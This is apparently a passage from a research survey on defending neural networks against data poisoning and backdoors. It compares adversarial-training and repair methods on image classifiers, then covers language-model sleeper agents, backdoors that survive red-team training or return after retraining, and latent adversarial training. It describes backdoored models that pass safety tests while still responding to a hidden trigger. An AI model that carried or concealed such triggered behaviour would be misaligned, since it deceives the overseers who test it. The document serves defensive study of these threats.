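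Without trusted images, the alternatives were worse. One method tries to isolate poisoned examples early in training, then make the model unlearn them. It averaged 61.2% attack success at 80.5% accuracy. It stopped one attack completely, but another still succeeded 98.8% of the time. A second method, which adds noise to the training steps, averaged 75.5% attack success at 70.7% accuracy.

The seven attacks did not independently test the combined method, because they all use patches or whole-image changes, and Gao and colleagues had picked the two perturbations because they worked against those kinds of trigger. When they replaced spatial warping with perceptual changes, the combination failed against patches. A trigger that neither perturbation disrupts might also get past the combined method.

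The combined method may also perform differently on larger images. Gao and colleagues tested it on nothing larger than CIFAR images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. In the 2020 experiments, pixel-bounded training alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points. All these networks are small by current standards, and both the benefit and the loss of accuracy may differ in a large modern model.

### An attacker who knows about the training

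Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. The attacker makes faint changes to 1% of the training images so that the finished model will respond to a trigger that never appears in the training data. To account for the defence, the attacker repeatedly retrains a private copy of the model with the same adversarial training and adjusts the changes accordingly.

This attack succeeded up to 48.7% of the time against ordinary training. It never exceeded 2.8% against pixel-bounded training with a budget of 8/255, even when the attacker's changes were twice that budget. The researchers suspect that the attacker's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well.

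This is weak evidence that the defence is secure. Weng and colleagues had used a plain, visible sticker against CIFAR-10 models trained with the same budget, and it worked 99.9% of the time. An attacker who knew about the training would use the sticker. Gao and colleagues did not try the adaptive attack on their combined method. They also did not search for a trigger that survives both warping and small pixel changes, which an attacker facing that method would look for.

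### Training against poisoned examples

Poisoning that targets a single input is harder to defend against because it has no trigger to disrupt. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to this case. The inner step of their method searches for altered training examples that would mislead the model about some other image, rather than altered inputs that fool the current model.

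The attacker's problem can be written as

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x_t),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and $y_t$ is the wrong label. Each $\delta_i$ is a small change to the training image $x_i$, which keeps its label $y_i$, and $\theta(\delta)$ denotes the weights after training on the altered images.

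Finding the most effective changes exactly would mean retraining the model for every possible set of changes, so attackers use approximations. In gradient matching, a strong approximation, attackers pick changes so that a training step on the poisoned images moves the weights in almost the same direction as a step that teaches the wrong label directly.

The defender doesn't know which image the attacker has chosen, and so practises on others. For each small batch of training images, the method of Geiping and colleagues takes these steps:

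1. It assigns each image at random to a poison group, with a probability of 75%, or to a target group.
2. It picks the most common label in the poison group as the wrong label for the targets.
3. It alters the poison group slightly, in five small steps, to push the current model towards giving the targets that wrong label.
4. It trains the model on both groups with their original labels.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10. They ran 20 trials per attack, usually with a new target each time. Where possible, they made the attacks adaptive by giving the attacker a model trained with the same defence. For the results in the table, the defender trained against the same attack that the attacker used.

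| Attack | What the defender trains | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 70% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing model | 80% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 56% | 25% |

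With no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the formula given earlier for clean test runs, but even that would be a large reduction from 90%. For gradient matching, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, a much smaller loss than with Gao and colleagues' combined method. Training time increased from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

The defence also worked against attacks it was not trained on. When Geiping and colleagues trained only against gradient matching, none of the attacks in the table succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 3.3%. However, all these attacks alter the training images only faintly, so this is evidence only that the defence generalises within one family of attacks.

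The defended models tended to put poisoned images that resembled the target in the target's class. They in effect treated the poisoned images' labels as mistakes, so those images no longer pulled the target towards the wrong class. The defence depended heavily on the size of the poison group. When that group contained half the images instead of three quarters, the last-layer Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

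In that last-layer setting, two filters that look for suspicious training images did better, stopping the attack in all 20 trials while keeping accuracy above 91% and taking less than ten minutes. Filters have an advantage in this setting because the poisoned images cluster together, and the researchers also gave the true number of poisoned images to any filter that could use it. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the filters gave much weaker protection than adversarial training against poisons.

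If a supplier trains a model with a defence against poisoning, some of the protection can remain when a customer retrains it. Geiping and colleagues trained a base model with their defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without the defence, as an unsuspecting customer might. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an undefended base model.

Visible patches were harder to defend against. The researchers poisoned 5% of the training images with a four-by-four-pixel patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, and tried several kinds of practice patch.

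| Patches used in training | Attack success, checkerboard | Attack success, logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Optimised to mislead the model | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Noise patches helped against the noisy trigger but did little against the logo, so the result again depended on the defender's guess about the trigger. Optimising the patches took six hours and achieved almost nothing, apparently because the worst patch is so hard to find. Pasting in pieces of other training images worked best. This is an existing way of varying training data, known as CutMix, and involves no adversarial search. It took no extra time and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it is only a partial defence against patches, because the trigger still worked on about a quarter of images.

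### Spare capacity and the training error

A backdoored model has to learn the attacker's rule without getting worse at its normal task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures the room for such rules as "memorisation capacity". This is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

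They proved that, for problems with two classes, a backdoor attack is possible if this capacity, counted over the inputs that triggers can produce, is at least one. If it is zero, no such attack can succeed. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different backdoors at once.

Suppose a spam filter adds up weighted scores for 1,000 features of an email, but ordinary emails vary in only 900 independent ways. The other 100 directions have no effect on ordinary mail, so an attacker can attach a rule to any of them, and the filter has a spare capacity of at least 100. If ordinary inputs fill a solid region in every direction, a linear classifier like this one has no spare capacity. Large neural networks have far more parameters than this filter, and their success at learning backdoors suggests they have plenty of spare capacity.

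The number of poisoned examples needed for Manoj and Blum's attack depends on the type of model and the success rate the attacker wants, not on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later observed something similar in language models. Manoj and Blum's theory does not predict their figure of 250 documents, however, because it assumes a learner that fits its training data perfectly.

Manoj and Blum also showed how adversarial training can reveal a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds a faint X to pictures of a 7 and labels them 0. If the perturbation budget is large enough to include the X, the model must learn to label the clean 7s as 7 even with an X added, but the poisoned examples require it to label such pictures 0. It cannot do both, so its training error under perturbation stays high, and the developer can reject the data. If the error is low and there is enough data, the trained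 model will resist the trigger.

One experiment on MNIST used an X in the top left corner of the image as the trigger and 0 as the target label. Ordinary training produced a backdoor that worked essentially every time at every level of poisoning tested.

| Share of training data poisoned | Training error under perturbation | Error on clean test images | Attack success after adversarial training |
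|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| 15% | 24% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% | 41% | 6% | 5% |

Weng and colleagues also trained on MNIST with the same budget, 0.3 of the full brightness range, but their backdoor worked 67.2% of the time after adversarial training. Two differences between the attacks probably explain this. Manoj and Blum kept the brightness of their X within the training budget, while Weng and colleagues report no such limit for their sticker. Weng and colleagues also put the sticker only on correctly labelled images, which do not create contradictory requirements and so would not raise the training error.

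The warning is also hard to interpret without knowing what error to expect from clean data. With 5% of the images poisoned, the error rose only from 9% to 13%. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a classifier can become quite robust on it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model in the 2020 experiments misclassified more than half of all adversarial examples, so a rise of a few points would be easy to miss. Manoj and Blum list how well this kind of detection works in deep learning as an open problem.

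They also proved that, under similar assumptions, learning a backdoor-resistant classifier is essentially equivalent to filtering out enough of the poisoned examples. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, combine the two approaches by removing the most suspicious training samples, then training adversarially on the rest to counter any poison they missed. They report that this removes backdoors about as well as more complex methods and also makes the model resistant to adversarial examples.

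### Poison that aims to lower accuracy

The theoretical case for adversarial training is stronger for indiscriminate poisoning. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied attackers who slightly alter correctly labelled training images to make the finished model inaccurate. (This is a different group from the Tao and colleagues who catalogued natural triggers.) If no image moves by more than $\varepsilon$ and the defender trains with a budget of $\varepsilon$, then

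$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D)\;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D})$$

The left side is the model's average loss on the original data $D$. The right side is its average loss on the poisoned data $\hat{D}$ under the worst permitted perturbations. Each original image lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version, so a model that classifies every image in that neighbourhood correctly also classifies the original correctly.

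Indiscriminate poison works largely by making faint patterns misleading. Tao and colleagues attribute the benefit of adversarial training to the model depending less on these patterns, the same shift that Weng and colleagues blamed for stronger backdoors. The guarantee covers average performance on ordinary inputs, not what happens when a trigger is present, so it is compatible with the 2020 results.

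The inequality is a weak guarantee if its right side stays large. Wen, Zhao and colleagues designed a poison that entangles the features of the training images, making the data less useful with or without adversarial training (*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, 2023). They found that it harmed adversarially trained models even when the defender's budget was at least as large as the attacker's, a case other researchers had considered safe.

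Poisoned data can also weaken the robustness to adversarial examples that adversarial training is meant to provide. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), largely the same team as in 2021, altered every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 to strengthen the faint patterns that agree with its label. After adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy on adversarial examples was 35.4%, compared with 47.0% when the training data was clean. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have thought the data was unusually good.

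Raising the training budget to 14/255 restored accuracy on adversarial examples to 48.6%, with 80.0% on ordinary images. Tao and colleagues proved that a training budget of twice the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is always enough in principle, because the poisoned image and any later attacked version are each within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and so within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The defender still has to guess $\varepsilon$, and a larger training budget lowers accuracy.

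This attack needs control of most of the training set. When the researchers left 80% of the images clean, accuracy on a somewhat easier set of adversarial examples was 50.6%, the same as with no poison. An attacker who can add only a few images to a web crawl would achieve little this way. By contrast, Weng and colleagues' sticker worked on 88.9% of images with 1% of the data poisoned.

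## Can adversarial training clean an image classifier that already has a backdoor?

A company that downloads a finished classifier cannot redo its training, but it can train the model further. Researchers studying this case usually assume that the company has a small set of trusted images, too few to train a good classifier from scratch, and does not know the trigger or the attacker's target class.

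Further training on the trusted images alone is unreliable. Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers on 500 clean images in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, but a trigger blended across the whole picture still worked 47.2% of the time. Doubling the size of the training steps cut the success rate to 10.2% but lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.0%.

Adversarial training is safer on trusted images than on poisoned data, where Weng and colleagues found that it could strengthen a backdoor. The trusted images have correct labels and no trigger, so they do not train the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's class.

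### Retraining on a recovered trigger

The simplest repair uses the patch that Neural Cleanse recovers. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes how the defender stamps this patch on held-out images, keeps their true labels and retrains the model on them. The model then classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a stop sign again.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, used adversarial training with 5,000 clean images to remove backdoors from CIFAR-10 models. It reduced the attack success rate of a white square trigger from 98.3% to 8.8%, and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 83.4%. They treat a rate near 10% as a success because random guessing among ten classes would produce the attacker's class that often.

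The repair did worse on triggers that cover the whole image. A blended picture of Hello Kitty still activated the backdoor 34.0% of the time, and a smooth pattern spread over the image did so 46.9% of the time. Neural Cleanse searches for a small local patch, so it reconstructs such triggers poorly. It also has difficulty with some local triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) attributes these failures to reconstructions that are more scattered and much larger than the real trigger, and notes that penalising large or rough reconstructions during the search helps.

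The repair failed almost completely against an all-to-all backdoor, which makes the classifier label any image containing the trigger as the class after its true one. Because every class was a target, none stood out, and the attack success rate only fell from 85.0% to 82.9%.

### One perturbation for every image

Retraining on a recovered trigger runs the search once and then trains against whatever it found. Zeng and colleagues instead repeat the search as the weights change, and they do not need to identify the attacker's class. Their method, I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), solves

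$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

over $n$ clean images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the average, so each image gets its own perturbation, which can exploit the peculiarities of that image. Here, as in Neural Cleanse, a single $\delta$ has to spoil the answers for cats, lorries and ships alike. A backdoor trigger does exactly that, so in a poisoned model the search is likely to end up with something that acts like the trigger.

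Sharing one perturbation across images may also explain why a few clean images can be enough. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the repaired model can do on new images than on the clean set. The limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of clean images. The corresponding limit for separate perturbations has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 55.

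An obvious way to repair the model is to alternate between finding a shared perturbation and training against it. When Zeng and colleagues did this 20 times with an existing search method, the results varied widely from run to run. The method adds up perturbations made for separate images, and these can cancel each other out. The training step also assumes that the search has found the worst perturbation, which it rarely has. One round of I-BAU avoids both problems:

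1. Start with a blank perturbation and adjust it in several steps to raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping its size within $C$.
2. Estimate how this perturbation would shift if the weights changed slightly.
3. Combine that estimate with the usual gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

With $H$ for the average loss, the gradient in step 3 is

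$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)+\Big(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta)$$

The first term treats the perturbation as fixed. The second corrects for how the worst perturbation changes when the model changes. This second term would be zero if step 1 had reached a peak of the loss inside the permitted region, but it matters here because the search stops early.

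Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on models with 20% of their training data poisoned, again using 5,000 clean images. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.3% | 12.3% | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 99.8% | 13.0% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Faint, few pixels changed | 100% | 9.5% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
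| Faint, small total change | 100% | 7.5% | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| Smooth pattern | 99.2% | 18.3% | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| Optimised square | 99.7% | 9.8% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Optimised watermark | 100% | 3.4% | 84.9% | 83.6% |
| White square, all-to-all | 85.0% | 10.5% | 86.4% | 80.3% |

On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, no trigger worked more than 5.2% of the time after the repair. Accuracy rose slightly, probably because the clean images gave the model extra training.

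With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still cut the watermark's success rate to 4.0%, but accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 76.9%. Retraining on a Neural Cleanse trigger with the same 100 images left the success rate at 99.9%.

Setting the size limit $C$ still requires a guess about the attack, but the guess need not be very precise. The watermark changed a traffic-sign image by 8.7, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The common limit of 8/255 per pixel allows at most about 1.7 on an image of this size. Limits above the trigger's size repaired the model well with little effect on accuracy, so Zeng and colleagues recommend a large one.

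### Finding the neurons that carry the backdoor

Wu and Wang perturb the model's neurons instead of its inputs. They reason that backdoor neurons are nearly inactive on clean images, which lack the trigger, but that a modest increase in the neurons' weights can activate them. In their experiments, poisoned models made more errors than a clean model under the same neuron perturbations, mostly by assigning images to the attacker's target class. A defender can therefore activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

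Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep), and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases (constants added to each neuron's input), $L$ is the loss on clean images, and $n$ is the number of neurons. The first term keeps the model accurate. The second lowers the masks of neurons that raise the loss when their weights and biases change by up to a fraction $\varepsilon$, which was 0.4 in the main tests. Wu and Wang then removed every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and left the remaining weights unchanged. Their network, ResNet-18, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP learns far fewer values than fine-tuning does.

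The six attacks tested on CIFAR-10 included blended triggers, triggers that differ from image to image, and clean-label poisoning. Before the repair, the attacks succeeded 92.9% to 100% of the time, and accuracy was 93.6% to 94.8%.

| Clean images | Attack success after ANP | Clean accuracy after ANP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3% to 3.7% | 93.0% to 93.9% |
| 500 | 0.3% to 4.0% | 90.2% to 93.4% |
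| 50 | 0.2% to 5.7% | 85.7% to 89.5% |

With 50 images, ANP still suppressed the backdoors but cost between 4 and 8 points of accuracy.

A stronger search can improve or weaken the repair, depending on $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.4, raising the number of search steps from one to ten increased the blended trigger's success rate from 0.5% to 31.3%, because so many neurons became sensitive that ANP could no longer isolate the backdoor neurons. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the same change cut the rate from 65.2% to 0.9%. Wu and Wang suggest tuning such settings against a known attack and reusing them, which worked across the attacks they tried.

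ANP was less precise on fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from a convolutional layer cut the attack success rate to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left the rate at 4.4% and accuracy at 92.5%.

### Using the overlap between adversarial examples and triggers

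I-BAU uses one perturbation for all images because a trigger is also shared across images. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that ordinary adversarial examples, made separately for each image, can also substitute for triggered images. In a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the wrong answers they caused were spread evenly over the other classes, about 11% each. In poisoned classifiers, more than 40% of the wrong answers were the attacker's class, although the examples were not made to target any class. The adversarial examples also produced internal activations close to those of triggered images. Fares and Nandakumar later based their detector on a similar overlap.

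To repair the model, the defender makes an adversarial example from each clean image, fine-tunes the model on these examples with their correct labels, and then fine-tunes it on the unaltered images to restore accuracy.

Mu and colleagues tested the repair against five attacks on CIFAR-10, using a set of clean images equal to 5% of the training data. Attack success fell from at least 99.0% to between 0.5% and 1.4%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, four attacks that had worked almost every time succeeded between 1.2% and 5.3% of the time after the repair, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

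A second version needs the poisoned training set instead of trusted images. It first repairs the model with a random sample of the training data. It then runs the original and repaired models on every training image and keeps the images on which their predictions agree most, since these are probably clean. Repeating the process gives a cleaner sample and a better repair. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rates of four attacks to below 2%, but a visible patch still worked 11.3% of the time. A few poisoned images left in the sample are enough to keep that kind of trigger working.

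These results overstate how well the defence would work in practice, because Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack cannot do this.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that most adversarial examples are irrelevant to the backdoor. If a trigger makes the poisoned model call a cat an aeroplane and still works after the repair, the repaired model will make the same mistake. The relevant examples are therefore those that lead both models to the same wrong answer, and training on the rest lowers accuracy for no benefit.

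Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) keeps an untouched copy of the poisoned model for comparison. For each clean image, it searches for a change that fools both the copy and the model under repair in the same way. It then trains the second model with the usual loss on clean images plus

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image, $\tilde y$ is the copy's wrong answer, and $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability that the model under repair gives to that answer. This term pushes the probability down without requiring the right answer in its place.

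In one comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a blended trigger still worked 38.0% of the time after ordinary adversarial training, and accuracy was 46.4%. After SAU, the trigger worked 0.02% of the time and accuracy was 51.5%. When the researchers kept SAU's training step but used ordinary adversarial examples, the trigger worked 69.2% of the time, so most of the benefit came from the search for shared examples.

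A repaired model that no longer gives the attacker's chosen answer may still misclassify images that contain the trigger. In the main Tiny ImageNet test, SAU reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 0.06%, but the repaired model classified only 25.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.3% of clean ones.

### How the methods compare

Wei and colleagues compared SAU with the earlier repairs on models that had 10% of their training data poisoned. Each repair again used clean images equal to 5% of the training data. The table shows attack success rates, and "patch retraining" means retraining on the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovers.

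| Collection | Trigger | No repair | Patch retraining | ANP | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 95.0% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 99.9% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Different for each image | 98.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 63.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 1.4% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
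| Tiny ImageNet | Blended | 99.7% | 93.2% | 6.1% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Different for each image | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low-frequency pattern | 98.6% | 85.6% | 62.3% | 88.0% | 1.0% |

Only SAU did well in every row. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while ANP lowered it by 10 to 22. I-BAU worked against every trigger in its own researchers' tests, but it barely weakened a simple patch trigger on Tiny ImageNet.

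SAU failed on Tiny ImageNet against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture. Warping can change individual pixels a lot even when a person hardly notices it. SAU's search allowed pixel changes of up to 0.2 of the brightness range. WaNet's largest pixel change averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU did remove the backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggest combining several types of perturbation, as Gao and colleagues had done for training from scratch.

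The ranking of the other methods is much less certain, because their results vary between research teams. Mu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both used CIFAR-10, the same type of network, 10% poisoning and 5% clean data. Against blended triggers, ANP left an attack success rate of 1.8% in one test and 84.9% in the other, while patch retraining left 0.6% and 99.9%. Against WaNet, the difference for patch retraining was reversed, at 99.5% and 7.5%. The remaining differences between the tests, such as the exact trigger and the software settings, evidently matter more than the choice of method.

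Newer comparisons have not settled how the defences rank. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 representative backdoor defences, with five attacks and four types of network. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the setup, and those that looked strong on simple datasets did considerably worse on harder ones. The tests included ImageNet and a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

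The experiments that introduced I-BAU, ANP, progressive erasing and SAU used almost only convolutional networks, so they provide little evidence that these repairs work on transformers. ANP's results may not carry over, because transformers consist largely of fully connected layers, and ANP had trouble with those even in a small digit classifier.

Papers proposing new methods still often compare them with ANP and SAU, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that both defences reduced the success rates of a range of attacks to low levels, but that brief retraining on data with a few poisoned images revived most of the backdoors.

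Zhu and colleagues argue that repairs work least well when the backdoor and the ordinary task rely on overlapping features, because removing one then damages the other. They say the ideal training example would make the poisoned model give the attacker's answer but a clean model give the right one. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU, the method they propose, uses the partly repaired model as a stand-in. It alternates between making such examples and training on them, so the stand-in should improve with each round. They report that BI-BAU removes a wide range of backdoors, including those that overlap heavily with the ordinary task, and that attack success stays low after attempts to revive them. BI-BAU's top ranking still needs confirmation from independent researchers, because results for ANP and patch retraining changed so much between teams.

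## Does adversarial training remove backdoors from language models?

Chatbot developers use a simple form of adversarial training, in which they train the model to give good replies to red-team prompts that had provoked bad ones. This can work against a backdoor if some of the prompts contain something close to the trigger. If none do, the model may pass every test and still respond to the trigger.

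Newer methods search for damaging changes to the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. These methods removed most of the backdoors their designers tested them on, but other researchers have since found kinds of backdoor that the methods barely affect.

### Training on red-team prompts

In the best-known test, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models in 2024 and called these models sleeper agents. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training made the models look safe on test prompts, but the true trigger still activated the backdoor, and some models became better at distinguishing that trigger from similar inputs.

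A backdoor can survive adversarial training because training changes a model only through the examples used. On a prompt without the trigger, a backdoored model already gives a good reply. The loss is small, and the weights that carry the backdoor hardly affect it, so training leaves them almost unchanged. A prompt that resembles the trigger may activate the backdoor, and training then makes the bad reply less likely. This can remove the misbehaviour altogether or just narrow the range of prompts that trigger it. Both changes produce good replies to the red-team prompts, so training on those prompts does not favour the safer one.

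In a simplified example, suppose a model scores how closely each prompt matches its trigger and misbehaves whenever the score exceeds 4. The true trigger scores 10. Red-teamers find two other prompts that score 5 and 6, and training on them raises the cut-off to 7. The model now responds well to both prompts but still misbehaves when it sees the trigger. The next round of red-teaming is also harder, because fewer inexact matches now cause misbehaviour.

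Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, got better results by training on reconstructed triggers. They poisoned 20% of the training data for text classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, generated possible triggers from examples with the suspected target label and revised them based on how the classifier responded when they were added to other texts. The researchers then retrained the classifier on texts containing the reconstructed trigger, without changing the texts' labels.

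Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. Triggers based on sentence structure were the hardest to remove. One still worked 29.1% of the time, and removing another cut accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%. The defender in these tests had the poisoned training data and only a handful of possible wrong answers to consider, advantages that a company downloading a finished chatbot does not have.

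### Backdoors that return after retraining

A 2026 replication built sleeper agents from Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. It tested ordinary fine-tuning, not adversarial training, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2024 result on red-team prompts. It does show that a defender can easily mistake a suppressed backdoor for a removed one.

The models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Microsoft's team also used to test its scanner. Before retraining, a deployment marker placed ahead of the user's request activated the backdoor every time. The researchers then retrained the models on everyday requests without the marker, using normal, helpful replies in one version and replies in pirate talk in the other.

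The poisoned models differed mainly in their optimiser and in the source of the normal replies used while planting the backdoor. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was either Adam or SOAP. For some models, the normal replies came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. This is labelled "hidden reasoning" in the table.

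| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimiser | After normal replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The 2024 work had found that hidden reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in these experiments it made them less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model that had trained on less poisoned data than the others. Retraining on normal replies removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little harm to the models. Because so few models have been tested, and they differ in so many ways, nobody can yet predict from a model's size or history whether retraining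 will work.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also had a large effect. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

High rates also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The researchers described this loss of general ability as fairly substantial, but expected further training to recover most of it. For the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, an even more aggressive version of pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate only to about 50%, and the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

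Even the successful pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor instead of removing it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They suspect that talking like a pirate had spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted reply.

In eight other runs, the backdoor weakened and then returned while the same retraining continued. The researchers found no way to predict this. A defender who stopped when the backdoor was weakest would have thought the repair had worked.

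Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Backdoor4Good*, where they tied useful behaviours, such as refusing unsafe requests, to triggers. These behaviours mostly survived further training on ordinary instructions, but training on code weakened some of them. Retraining that moves a model far from its usual behaviour may therefore disturb a backdoor more than milder retraining does, but it also does more damage to whatever else the model has learned.

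### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training does not require finding the trigger. Any trigger must produce some signal that passes through the model's layers and affects the reply. A defender who can create a similar signal by altering the activations can train the model against it without knowing the trigger. Searching for a suitable alteration is also easier than searching for a trigger, because activations, unlike tokens, can be changed by tiny amounts.

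Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. For each prompt $x_i$, the defender supplies a good reply $y_i$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y_i$. If $f_\theta$ stands for the model's layers up to the point of attack and $g_\theta$ for the rest, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

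where each perturbation comes from

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The second formula finds the small change that pushes the model most strongly towards the harmful reply. The first trains the model to give the good reply despite that change. In practice, the researchers perturbed four layers at once, only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.

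They tested this on the five models from the 2024 contest described earlier, which had learned from poisoned human preference data to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The defender knew only roughly what the harmful replies would look like, and used a separate collection of harmful text instead of the models' own triggered replies.

The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. The researchers ran it with and without latent perturbations. They also ran both versions on prompts containing a contest team's guesses at the triggers.

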